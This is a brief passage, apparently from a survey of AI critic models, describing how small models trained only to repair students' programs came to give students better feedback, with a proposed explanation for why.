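Critics may also improve without training on feedback. In *Direct Repair Optimization*, Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas trained small models to repair students' programs, using no feedback written by people or other models. The models' feedback to students improved, presumably because learning to fix faults helped them recognise faults, and neither a reviewer's finished comment nor a pair of comments shows how to do that.
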